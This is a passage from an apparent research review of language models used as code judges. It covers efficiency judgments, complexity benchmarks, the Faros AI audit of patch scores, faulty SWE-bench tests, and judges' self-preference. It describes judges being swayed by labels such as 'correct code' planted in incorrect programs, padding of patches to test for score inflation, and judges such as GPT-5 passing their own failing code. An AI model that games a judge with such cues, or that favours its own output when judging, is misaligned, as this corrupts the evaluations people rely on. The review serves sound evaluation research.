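| Longest common subsequence | B, dynamic programming | 5 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Greatest common divisor, second pair | A, the plain version of Euclid's algorithm | 0 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Knapsack | A, trying every combination | 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Sorting | A, bubble sort | 0 | 1, 3, 1 |

Ratings from 0 to 2 favour A, so at least two of the three experts agreed with the model's choice in every example. The model's ratings showed a stronger preference than most of the experts' ratings did, but any wrong choice it made was one that most of the experts also made.

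The first pair is the best evidence that gpt-5-mini favoured simple code over efficient code. Program A finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. For 1 and 10,000, this takes 9,999 subtractions, while a method that uses division needs only one or two steps. One expert's comment indicates that A calls itself for each subtraction. Python by default stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so A would then fail on this input. According to the model's explanation, subtraction can scale worse, but A is the better choice for small and moderate numbers because it is short and easy to read, and B calculates extra coefficients that the task doesn't require. The model gave too little weight to how badly A scales, though it doesn't seem to have mistaken A for the faster algorithm on large inputs.

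In the subsequence example, a human appears to have made the error that Mokhova and colleagues attribute to the model. The task is to find the longest sequence of letters that appears in the same order in two strings. Program A tries the possibilities recursively and repeats much of its work. The usual version of this method makes about 276 billion function calls for two 20-letter strings with no letters in common. Program B uses dynamic programming, which stores and reuses intermediate results, so it fills a table of only 400 entries for the same strings. One expert slightly preferred A and wrote that its comments were more precise, "even if more complex". (The expert calls program A option B, probably because the researchers randomised the order in which experts saw the programs.) gpt-5-mini strongly preferred the dynamic program and correctly compared its O(mn) time, for strings of lengths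 m and n, with exponential time.

Both programs in the second divisor pair appear to have the same time complexity, since each takes O(log n) divisions, where n is the smaller number. Program A is the plain version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after division until the remainder is zero. Program B is an extended version that also calculates coefficients, so it does more work at each step. The label "more computationally complex" is therefore odd for A, but it may refer to the memory A needs for its nested calls, because the researchers' definition of complexity includes memory. As a judgment about speed, the model's preference for A was right, and all three experts shared it.

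The knapsack task is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Program A tries every combination, which means more than a billion for 30 items. Program B uses dynamic programming and would fill about 300,000 table entries for 30 items and a weight limit of 10,000. But B returns only the best value, while A also returns the chosen items. The task description asks for both the items and dynamic programming, so each program meets one of the two requirements. The first reason gpt-5-mini gives for choosing A is that B doesn't return the items, which is a point about functional correctness rather than appearance. Its explanation also mentions A's simplicity and, as a drawback, A's exponential running time.

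This explanation also comes closest to crediting a library, because it lists A's use of Python's "built-in combinatorics" as an advantage. Those functions are part of Python, not NumPy. None of the five examples mentions NumPy, so the claim about it rests on the researchers' description of ratings they didn't print.

### Bubble sort against a slow merge sort

Mokhova and colleagues present the sorting example as a case in which gpt-5-mini relied on superficial features or ignored known complexity bounds. Program A is a bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order and takes O(n²) time. Program B is a merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. The textbook version takes O(n log n) time, and an expert who slightly preferred B gave that running time as the reason.

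The model chose the bubble sort. According to its explanation, this particular merge sort is inefficient and could be slower in practice than the bubble sort, because it uses `pop(0)` to remove the first item of a list. Python then has to move every remaining item one place forward.

Its point about `pop(0)` is correct. Emptying a list of m items from the front moves about m²/2 pointers, the small references through which Python lists hold their items. The final merge empties two lists of n/2 items, which takes about n²/4 moves. The merges just before it empty four lists of n/4 items, which takes about n²/8. Adding up all the levels gives

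n²/4 + n²/8 + n²/16 + … ≈ n²/2

This merge sort is therefore O(n²) rather than the textbook O(n log n). On a shuffled list of 10,000 items, it moves about 50 million pointers, while bubble sort makes about 50 million comparisons.

The two kinds of step don't take the same time, however. The timings here are rough estimates, not measurements, and don't come from Mokhova and colleagues. Python interprets each comparison in the bubble sort separately, at perhaps 50 nanoseconds each, so the comparisons take about 2.5 seconds, before counting the swaps. Compiled code moves the merge sort's pointers in bulk. Fifty million 8-byte pointers come to 400 megabytes, which a typical computer can copy in roughly 0.04 seconds. The merge sort also needs about 130,000 ordinary steps to compare and append items, which add a few hundredths of a second. It would probably finish in about a tenth of a second,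 at least 20 times as fast as the bubble sort.

So the model identified a real flaw that the expert didn't mention, but probably drew the wrong conclusion from it. Bubble sort could be faster on a very short list, or on one already in order, because this version stops after a pass without swaps. For general use, the merge sort is the better choice. The error was in comparing how much work two operations take, and nothing in the explanation suggests that comments or a library caused it.

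### Can a model tell which program is faster?

Liu and colleagues tested this directly with 352 pairs of correct programs, counting the instructions the processor executed to determine which program in each pair was faster. They removed all comments and prompted the judges to choose the more efficient program. Three developers also judged each pair by majority vote. In a separate test, the same judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect program.

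| Judge | Accuracy on speed | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 74.9% | 84.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | 68.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.6% | 48.5% |

The models did better on speed than on correctness, while the developers did the reverse. The models may have found speed easier because an extra loop is easy to see, whereas a bug may be a single wrong character. The speed pairs may also have been fairly easy, since Liu and colleagues avoided pairing solutions that were next to each other in speed.

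These figures show that the judges could often find the faster program, but not how they did it. In ordinary code, a short solution that uses a suitable built-in function may well be faster than a long one with nested loops, so a judge that always chose the more compact program could score well without working out the running time. To rule this out, the test would need enough pairs in which the more compact program is slower, as the `count` line is in the repeated-number example.

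Naming a program's complexity is harder than choosing the faster of two programs. In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for the time complexity of 640 Python solutions to 311 contest problems. To label the correct answers, they ran each solution on growing inputs and fitted a curve to the running times. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was right 64.2% of the time. Always answering O(n) would have scored 39.5%. The labels agreed with a human reviewer in only 84% of the cases checked, so even a model that always matched the reviewer would probably not have scored much higher than that.

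The results also suggest that models sometimes give the usual complexity for a problem instead of working out the complexity of the given program. On the most efficient type of solution to each problem, the best model scored 75.4%, but always answering O(n) scored 68.5%. Chambon and colleagues therefore checked whether a model classified both the fast and slow solutions to the same problem correctly. The best model did this for 41.4% of problems, and a fixed answer did it for none. A judge that recognised the problem and assumed the standard solution would miss the slow programs that an efficiency check is supposed to find.

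Chambon and colleagues go further and say that models don't understand how adding an unnecessary sort can turn an O(n) program into an O(n log n) one. Their evidence comes mainly from a different task, in which models had to write solutions with a given complexity. When asked for a slower solution, the models often failed to produce one, although adding an unnecessary sort to a fast solution would have been enough. This shows that they didn't use the trick, but not whether they would overlook the cost of such a sort when reading someone else's code. That matters here because an unnecessary sort can look like careful preparation of the data.

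Later models have improved on these results. *CWM* (2025) describes an open model that ranked second on the benchmark's public leaderboard for classifying all of a problem's solutions by time complexity, though it did less well on memory. The 2024 and 2025 scores therefore apply only to the models tested, and judges in late 2026 may do better.

Models trained on measured running times can also learn to tell a lot about a program's speed from its text, without running it. *HPC-Coder* (2023) trained a model to predict whether a change would slow a program down, and it was right for 88% of the changes in two scientific software projects and 92% in a set of contest programs. In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), a model predicted the running times of contest submissions, and its predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking (1 is a perfect match). Without the problem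 statement, the correlation was still 0.85. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising which problems take longest, but the model could also pick out the faster submissions to a single problem.

High accuracy on familiar data can still depend on cues that fail elsewhere. *TASTY* (Moudgalya, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) trained small language models to sort programs into seven complexity classes. The best of them, GraphCodeBERT, reached 92% accuracy on Java programs. Without further training, the Java-trained version scored 24% on Python, where always answering O(n) would have scored 55%. Nested loops have the same complexity in both languages, so the model must have relied heavily on features particular to the Java programs. These models were tiny by current standards, so their failure doesn't show that a modern judge would have the same problem.

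The same study weakly suggests that unused code can affect a complexity estimate. GraphCodeBERT scored 80% on the Java programs in an earlier paper, and 92% after Moudgalya and colleagues trained and tested it on versions without unused functions and variables. But the two scores come from different research groups. The model could also read only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so removing unused code let it read more of the relevant code. This explains the higher score more simply than the model treating unused code as a sign of high complexity.

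### Do comments or names change a judgment of speed?

Only one of these studies varied the comments and measured the effect on efficiency judgments. Liu and colleagues trained their two preference models both with and without comments in the training programs, then tested each version on pairs with and without comments. These are the results on the 352 speed pairs:

| Comments in training | Comments in the test | 12B model | 7B model |
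|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| No | Yes | 69.3% | 67.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 64.5% | 67.6% |
| Yes | No | 57.4% | 60.2% |

In this test, adding comments barely changed how accurately the models trained without comments picked the faster program. Their accuracy changed by +0.5 and −1.7 points, which could easily be chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points with 352 pairs. The same comments lowered their accuracy at picking the correct program by more, 3.9 and 6.2 points.

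For the models that had trained with comments, however, removing the comments lowered accuracy on speed by about 7 points in both cases, which suggests that they had learned to use comments when judging efficiency. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a comment such as "store results to avoid recomputing them" is fair evidence about speed, and on these pairs the comments helped more than they misled. Still, training with comments seems to have made the models depend on them, because they ended up less accurate than the models that had never seen any.

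The experiment can't show whether a comment gives a program an unfair advantage. The researchers added or removed comments for whole test sets, so any bonus would often have applied to both programs and cancelled out. Nobody in these studies put a comment such as "optimised, runs in O(n)" on only the slower program. Such a comment would be the closest equivalent of Moon and colleagues' "correct code" label.

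Names could also mislead a judge. A function called `binary_search` should take O(log n) time, but a programmer could give that name to a function that checks every item in turn. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated programs, leaving the behaviour unchanged. They tested models including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B on tasks such as summarising code and matching it to a description. Misleading names generally lowered performance, and the models often described what the names suggested instead of what the code did. The effect was smaller in a task where the model could work out the answer from nearby code. The study didn't test time complexity, but its results suggest that a misleading name would do less harm when a slow loop is visible in the nearby code than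 when it is inside another function.

Models also use information other than names. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise implementations of known algorithms with the names replaced by random ones. The models still recognised most of them. Fewer of their positive answers were wrong, possibly because the name "sort" could no longer lead them to mistake another method for a bubble sort.

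Recognising an algorithm helps in judging its speed, but it isn't enough. The code in Mokhova and colleagues' example is a real merge sort, but one list operation makes it O(n²). A judge that relied on merge sort's usual complexity would get this wrong even if it ignored every name and comment.

### Does writing NumPy too often mean rewarding it?

Language models overuse popular libraries when they write code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. The reference solutions to 305 of these tasks don't use NumPy, but the models used it in answers to 192 of the 305 (63%). This count appears to combine all eight models, each of which answered every task three times, so a task may have been counted even if only one of its 24 answers used NumPy.

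This result is less striking because the prompt told the models to use an external library, and a model that has to import something may well choose the most familiar option. But Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they repeated the test with stricter and looser versions of the instruction. They also found that models sometimes imported libraries that seemed to have no purpose in the code. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder once imported TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, when asked to write the initial code for a database project.

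A model that overuses NumPy in its own code won't necessarily overrate it as a judge, because writing and judging are different tasks. A model writing code has to choose one of many continuations, and common patterns in its training data make NumPy a likely choice even if the model doesn't tend to rate it highly. A judge has two finished programs and can compare what they do. When Twist and colleagues asked models to rank the best libraries for a project, each model's ranking only weakly matched the libraries it used in its own code.

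There is also reason to think the habit might carry over. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges tend to favour their own output. If they do so because the text looks familiar, they might also favour other programs that use the same libraries. That would be a preference for familiar code rather than a belief that NumPy is fast, and the two would lead to different results when the prompt asks specifically about speed.

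To see whether a judge believes that NumPy is fast, researchers would need programs in which NumPy makes the code slower. Here is one that collects the squares of the numbers in a list:

```python
out = np.array([])
for x in a:
    out = np.append(out, x * x)
```

And here is one that does the same job with an ordinary Python list:

```python
out = []
for x in a:
    out.append(x * x)
```

NumPy's `append` copies the whole array each time it adds a number, so the first program takes O(n²) time. For 10,000 numbers, it copies about 50 million values. Python's list leaves spare room for new items and rarely copies anything, so the second program takes O(n) time. A judge that treated NumPy as a sign of efficiency would choose the first program. None of the studies above reports a test of judges on such a pair. That test would need measured running times as labels, because both programs would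 pass ordinary pass-or-fail tests of the code. In *EFFIBENCH-X*, for example, Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) time generated programs against the fastest human solutions they could find.

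## Does the effect appear in code that nobody has altered?

Judges seem to score some models' failed code higher than others' only partly because it comes closer to working, but ordinary comments are probably not another reason. The main evidence is *The effort halo*, an audit by the software company Faros AI of its own judge. Faros AI sells a product that compares coding models on a customer's past engineering work, and the audit ends with an invitation to request a demo. It was published on the company's website without peer review and doesn't name the two judge models used. The audit is still useful because it covers both unaltered code and edited copies of the same code.

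### Scores for patches that pass no tests

For each task, one model explores the codebase and writes a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a correct solution should do. A separate judge model then uses the rubric to score each patch, or set of changes to the codebase, from 0 to 1. The judge doesn't run the code or get information about which model wrote the patch.

Faros AI took 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software projects and hidden tests check the result. Seven models attempted every task. On the patches that failed, average scores ranged from 0.87 for gemini-flash-3 to 0.68 for gemini-flash-lite-3.1, with gpt-5 at 0.86 and claude-opus-4-7 at 0.85.

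This spread of 0.19 doesn't show a bias by itself, because a strong model's failed patches may be closer to working and deserve more credit. Faros AI therefore looked separately at patches that passed none of their tests. In that group, the highest average score, 0.86, went to a model that had solved only 16% of all the tasks. A model that had solved 33% scored lower, although its failed patches looked closer to valid solutions when Faros AI reviewed them by hand.

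The company also compared coding tools, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. For this it used SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. These are the average scores for failed patches:

| Base model | Agentless | Tools | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | not compared | 0.40 |

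The gap between Agentless and SWE-agent is 0.21 for both models. Faros AI calls this its strongest test, because the model stays the same and only the tool changes. But a tool also affects which tasks a model solves and how far it gets on the rest. These averages include patches that passed some of their tests, so they mix near misses with complete failures. If a tool cut the model off halfway or left a temporary script in the patch, the score would fall for reasons other than coding style.

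A comparison of four newer systems avoids some of this problem because they had similar ability, each solving between 58% and 68% of its tasks. Their average scores on patches that passed no tests still differed by 0.10. The system with the highest average had solved 60% of its tasks, and the one with the lowest had solved 66%. Faros AI doesn't report how many patches each average covers, and systems this good produce few patches that fail every test, so chance may account for part of the gap.

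The judge can still be useful for ranking models. In earlier checks, Faros AI ranked models by the scores of their failed patches, and the order closely matched the models' actual ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The company estimates that the judge can reliably separate two models when their scores differ by about 0.07, or about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

### Comments correlate with higher scores but don't cause them

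Faros AI first suspected that comments were inflating the scores. Models that scored higher than their ability warranted also wrote more comment lines, with a correlation of +0.50. The correlation was +0.54 for error handling and +0.71 for logging (lines that record what a program is doing as it runs).

To test whether comments caused the higher scores, Faros AI made matched pairs of failed patches that differed only in their comments. Adding neutral comments, or comments that repeated the wording of the task, changed the average score by −0.009. Professional-sounding comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003. Removing the model's original comments changed it by −0.006. The company couldn't distinguish any of these changes from zero.

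A correlation can vanish like this when comments are correlated with something else that affects the score. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one model comments heavily and its failed patches meet 9 of 10 checklist items, while another comments little and its failed patches meet 7. The model that comments more then also scores higher. But adding comments to the second model's patches doesn't make them meet more items, so a judge that follows the checklist won't raise their scores.

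The correlation may also be partly chance, since it compares models rather than individual patches. If it covers only the seven models in the main comparison, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.9. Even the interval for logging's +0.71 correlation would include zero.

The removal test is the most relevant to the ordinary comments that programmers and models write, because it used comments already in the code. Its result fits the small loss of accuracy that Jiang and colleagues measured when they removed comments from pairs of programs. However, Jiang and colleagues measured how often judges chose the working program, while Faros AI looked only at the scores of failed patches, so the Faros AI result can't show whether comments raise the score of a correct patch.

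Faros AI then added about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, leaving the faulty logic unchanged. The average score fell by 0.05. It also fell by 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript and by 0.03 for Go, and larger additions lowered scores more. Unchanged control patches kept almost the same scores when judged again. Scores fell most on checklist items about staying within the scope of the task, which is reasonable because the added code was unnecessary. Padding patches in this way would therefore not help a code generator score higher with this judge.

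### Is overall structure the cause?

Faros AI found no benefit from comments, logging or error handling, so it concludes that the judge responds to the overall structure of a patch, meaning how the author divides up the logic, chooses abstractions and fits the new code into the old. The company acknowledges that it reached this conclusion by elimination. It never changed the structure of a patch while keeping everything else the same.

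This argument by elimination leaves out some alternatives. The number of files changed and the number of helper functions also correlated with higher scores, at +0.36 and +0.32, but Faros AI reports no experiment that varied either one. A patch could also meet most of the checklist and still pass no tests, if every test depends on the one part that is wrong. A high score would then be fair partial credit for work that the tests can't measure.

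Faros AI also argues that logging and error handling are too rare to matter, since only about 3% of failed patches contain logging and about 10% contain error handling. The argument is sound for logging. Even if one of the seven models had written all the logging, and each model had the same number of failed patches, only 21% of that model's failed patches would contain it. Each of those would have to gain 0.9 points to raise the model's average by 0.19. For error handling, the same calculation gives 70% of the patches and a gain of 0.27 points each, which is large but possible. The experiment with added wrappers is evidence against this explanation, but a judge may respond differently to wrappers placed around finished code than to error handling planned from the start.

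A researcher could test the structural explanation directly by rewriting one model's failed patches in another model's style, without repairing them, and having the judge score both versions. *The Stylistic Blind Spot*, presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, describes a similar tool, BenchPrism, which rewrites benchmarks in different coding styles. The paper concerns bias in "LLM code evaluation", which could mean either using models to judge code or measuring models' own coding ability. The project's GitHub description suggests the second meaning, because it presents BenchPrism as a way to "evaluate LLMs on" the rewritten benchmarks.

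The models in that study therefore appear to be solving tasks, not judging other programs. Their results changed by between -14.92% and +7.51%, enough to alter some rankings. This suggests that the style of the code in a task affects how well a model handles it, but it isn't evidence that judges reward a particular style. *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* gives a closer hint. It tested ten models on 92 pairs of equivalent Python snippets in which the more idiomatic one ran slower. Every model was almost always wrong, with high confidence, on at least one kind of idiom, though the kind differed between models.

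### Some of the failed patches may be correct

If a patch is correct and the tests wrongly reject it, the judge is right to give it a high score. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show that such wrong rejections are a serious possibility in both benchmarks that Faros AI used.

For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention.

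One of the faulty problems concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. The problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the problem description. A correct patch that uses any other name causes an import error, so none of the tests in that file can run. Such a patch could easily end up in Faros AI's group of complete failures.

That group may also contain near misses. Each SWE-bench problem has new tests for the requested change and regression tests for behaviour that already worked. A failed patch will often pass the regression tests, so "no tests passed" presumably refers to the new ones. If a problem has only one new test, a patch that misses a single edge case passes no new tests.

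In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-bench Pro. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

Some tests check too little, which lets incomplete patches pass but doesn't make correct ones fail. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 25% of tasks where a correct patch might fail because of strict tests or poor instructions.

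These figures give a rough upper limit on how much the faults could explain. Assume that the 217 tasks Faros AI used are as faulty as the whole benchmark. Out of every 100 tasks, a model that solves 33 fails 67, and in up to 25 of those its patch might be correct. That is 37% of its failures. Now suppose that the judge has no style bias. It gives incorrect patches an average of 0.68, the lowest average in the comparison, and every correct patch a perfect score. The model's average would then be

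0.68 + 0.37 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.80

For a model with this solve rate, faulty tests could therefore account for at most about 0.12 of a 0.19 gap. The true share is probably much smaller, because weaker models' failures will also include some correct patches.

The model that scored higher despite solving fewer tasks is harder, but not impossible, to explain this way. The difference between solving 16% and 33% of 217 tasks is about 37 tasks, and roughly 54 of the tasks may reject correct patches. The two models could be closer in ability than in solve rate if one matched the hidden details more often, perhaps because it had seen the original solutions in training. OpenAI found evidence that such exposure helped models on SWE-bench Verified, but found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro.

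Faulty tests distort the comparison of the four newer systems most. Good systems solve most of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A system that solves 60% of the problems fails 200, and the 82 faulty ones could make up 41% of those failures. By the earlier arithmetic, that would be enough to produce a gap of 0.10 without any style bias.

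Faros AI checked for patches that were nearly right but failed for a mechanical reason, such as a broken import. These patches made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified, and removing them hardly changed the results. This check may catch cases like the pylint one, but it would miss a correct patch that fails for a reason such as the tests expecting a particular error message. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by repeating its audit on only the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found sound.

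The problem isn't unique to SWE-bench. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* discarded 59 of 460 problems in another benchmark because their reference solutions failed the tests.

The comment experiments are much more reliable. They compare each patch with an edited copy of itself, so it matters little whether the original was correct. The only complication is that a patch with a nearly perfect score has little room to improve.

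### Do judges prefer their own code?

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour programs it wrote, could also cause the gaps between models. Faros AI doesn't name its judges, so readers can't tell whether one came from the same family as the highest-scoring models. The gaps remained when the company switched judges, but it doesn't say whether the models stayed in the same order.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. To tell self-preference from good judgment, researchers therefore need cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong.

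Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, created such cases from 177 contest problems. They turned each of 5,685 unit tests into a checklist item and asked twelve models whether given programs would pass it. The same twelve models had written the programs. For each judge, the researchers calculated

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failed tests that it marks as passed) / (average share for unrelated models' failed tests)

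A ratio of 1 means that the judge is no more lenient with itself than with models from other families. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio but is also the most accurate judge. It rarely misjudges other models' programs, so even a moderate error rate on its own programs gives a large ratio. For example, if it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failed tests, a ratio of 20 would mean it wrongly passed 20% of its own.

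A good model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7 in the hardest group and 14.7 in the next hardest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is consistent with no self-preference, but rose to 7.4 in the easiest.

These ratios don't show that GPT-5 favors its own coding style, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when judging that program. It would then approve the mistake no matter which model had written the code. The control for difficulty doesn't rule this out, because it measures what is hard for twelve judges on average, not for GPT-5 in particular. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have GPT-5 judge programs that contain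 the same mistake but are written in different models' styles.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mathematics, factual questions and code in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Judges favoured their own wrong answers particularly when they were bad at solving the task themselves, which fits the idea of a shared mistake. Letting a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias. Pombal and colleagues, however, found no benefit from more reasoning on a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions.

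They also found that self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own output and with the length of that output. It correlated less closely with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. This is some evidence against the simple theory that judges favour whatever looks most familiar, although a correlation can't rule the theory out.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style may influence judges because the judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the code. Twelve judges averaged 79% on pairs of programs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the same model wrote both programs in each pair, so a preference for its style would apply to both. The simpler explanation is that the bugs in Gemini's programs were harder to find.

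### Why did comments matter so little here?

Faros AI's comments had almost no effect, while some that Moon and colleagues added to contest programs changed many verdicts. The type of comment may explain much of the difference. Moon and colleagues' short label "correct code" reduced GPT-4o's rejections of incorrect Python programs by about a fifth. Failed patches in the Faros AI audit scored roughly 0.8 on average, so the judge considered items worth about 0.2 unmet. Reducing that 0.2 by a fifth would have raised the score by about 0.04, much more than the +0.003 that Faros AI measured.

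But Faros AI's persuasive comments are more like the longer ones Moon and colleagues tested, which credited an expert and promised a correct result. Those reduced GPT-4o's rejections of incorrect Python programs by only about 4%, and an effect of that size would have raised Faros AI's scores by less than 0.01. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Faros AI doesn't report testing the bare label or false descriptions of the code, which had the largest effects on GPT-4o.

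The checklist may also protect the judge because its questions are narrower than the verdict that Moon and colleagues asked for. The label "correct code" nearly matches that verdict, but a general claim of correctness doesn't answer a question such as whether the patch handles an empty input. Faros AI found no benefit from comments that repeat the wording of the task, even though these might seem to answer the checklist's questions.

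Patches also differ from whole programs. A label on the first line of a short contest program is hard to miss, but it may stand out less in a patch that changes several files. A patch also has a scope that the judge can check, unlike a contest program, so unnecessary additions can count against it.

Faros AI's judges are probably newer than most of those that Moon and colleagues used, which may also make them harder to sway. It's hard to tell how much this matters because Faros AI doesn't name its judges. To separate these explanations, a researcher could add the same set of comments to both contest programs and patches, then have an older and a newer judge each assess every version twice, once with a checklist and once with a single verdict.

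## Do judges value readability more than developers do?

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, found that judges gave clear code less weight than developers did when choosing between code completions, and perhaps also between edits. In chat, judges gave explanations of the code more weight than developers did. The comparison uses developers' choices between two suggestions, so it measures something different from the earlier experiments, which relied on test results or edited copies. A developer may pick a suggestion for its names or its fit with the rest of the file even if it turns out not to work.

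### 500 choices in each of three settings

The researchers call their method TRACE. They took 500 choices from each of three collections:

- Completion: an extension for a code editor showed two ways to continue the code, and the programmer picked one to insert.
- Instructed edits: the programmer highlighted some code, typed an instruction and chose between two rewritten versions.
- Chat: a user asked a coding question on a public website and chose between two replies.

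The completion data include only cases in which the programmer picked the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without reading the second.

Thirteen judges then chose between the same pairs: seven general-purpose models, four language models trained as judges, and two reward models. The researchers built a ten-item rubric for each setting to describe how the answers in a pair differed. GPT-4o proposed items from sample pairs, three engineers explained their preferences on 30 pairs per setting, and a language model merged the items from both sources.

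GPT-5.1 scored every pair on every item. The score s is 1 if answer B satisfies the item better, −1 if answer A does, and 0 if neither does. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and set the score to 0 if the result changed with the order. When they repeated the scoring, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91.

In the last step, they fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. Leaving out any constant term, the model is

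x = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Each coefficient β shows how strongly an item is associated with being chosen when the other nine items are equal. Mittal and colleagues report the judge's coefficient minus the developers', so a negative difference means the judge gave the item less weight than the developers did.

For example, GPT-5's coefficient for clarity in completions is 0.50 lower than the developers'. If the developers' coefficient were 0.6 (an invented number), GPT-5's would be 0.1. Given two answers that differ only in clarity, developers would then choose the clearer one 65% of the time and GPT-5 would choose it 52% of the time. If the developers' coefficient were only 0.2, GPT-5's would be −0.3, and the figures would be 55% and 43%. In both cases, GPT-5's odds of choosing the clearer answer are 0.61 times the developers' odds. The difference alone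 therefore can't show whether GPT-5 slightly favors or slightly disfavors clear code.

### Less weight on clarity, except in chat

These are the judges whose weights differed detectably from the developers' on the most relevant items:

| Setting and item | Judge's coefficient minus developers' |
|---|---|
| Completion, clarity | Prometheus 2 −0.92, GRM-Gemma-2B −0.72, Skywork Critic −0.61, GPT-5 mini −0.58, GPT-5 −0.50 |
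| Completion, functional alignment | GRM-Gemma-2B +0.69, PairRM +0.67, GPT-5 +0.57, GPT-5 mini +0.52 |
| Edits, clarity | DeepSeek-R1 −0.53, Llama 3.1 70B −0.43, Skywork Critic +0.49 |
| Chat, explanation of the code | GPT-5 +0.36, o3-mini +0.33, GPT-4o +0.30, Skywork Critic +0.28 |
| Chat, domain-specific detail | o3-mini −0.74, Prometheus 2 −0.70, GPT-5 mini −0.63 |

The rubric's clarity items cover much of this debate about readability and comments. For completions, its example of clear code is `user_count = len(users)` rather than `uc = len(u)`. For edits, the clear version has both a longer name and a comment. In one edit that Mittal and colleagues describe, the developer chose the version with more comments and less error handling, and the judge chose the other.

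In completions, judges give more weight than developers to functional alignment (a positive difference) and less to clarity (a negative one). This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges favoured readable code over working code more than developers do. The pattern is hard to explain by judges being more consistent than people. Random choices pull all of a person's coefficients towards zero, so a more consistent judge with the same priorities would seem to give more weight to everything that developers value, including clarity.

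The judges' instructions may explain part of the result. The completion prompt told them to choose the answer that fits the code around the gap, and to consider relevance, accuracy and style. Developers had no such instructions and had to work with the names afterwards.

Mittal and colleagues report that judges also underweight clarity when judging edits, but the evidence is much weaker. Two judges gave clarity detectably less weight than developers did, and one gave it more. Comparing 13 judges on ten items takes 130 comparisons, so a 5% error rate would produce six or seven detectable differences even if every judge had the developers' priorities, and the researchers found six. Across all three settings, they found 35, where chance would produce about 20. Chance could produce more than that, because each comparison treats the developers' coefficient as exact. If that coefficient happened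 to come out too high, every judge would appear to undervalue the item.

Judges leaned towards the more readable answer only in chat. Mittal and colleagues describe this as judges preferring longer explanations and humans preferring shorter ones. That goes further than the table, which shows only that judges gave explanation more weight than humans did. The item is about how clear and detailed an explanation is, not how long. It covers comments inside the code, but a chat reply usually has text around the code too, so the result doesn't show that the comments themselves swayed the judges.

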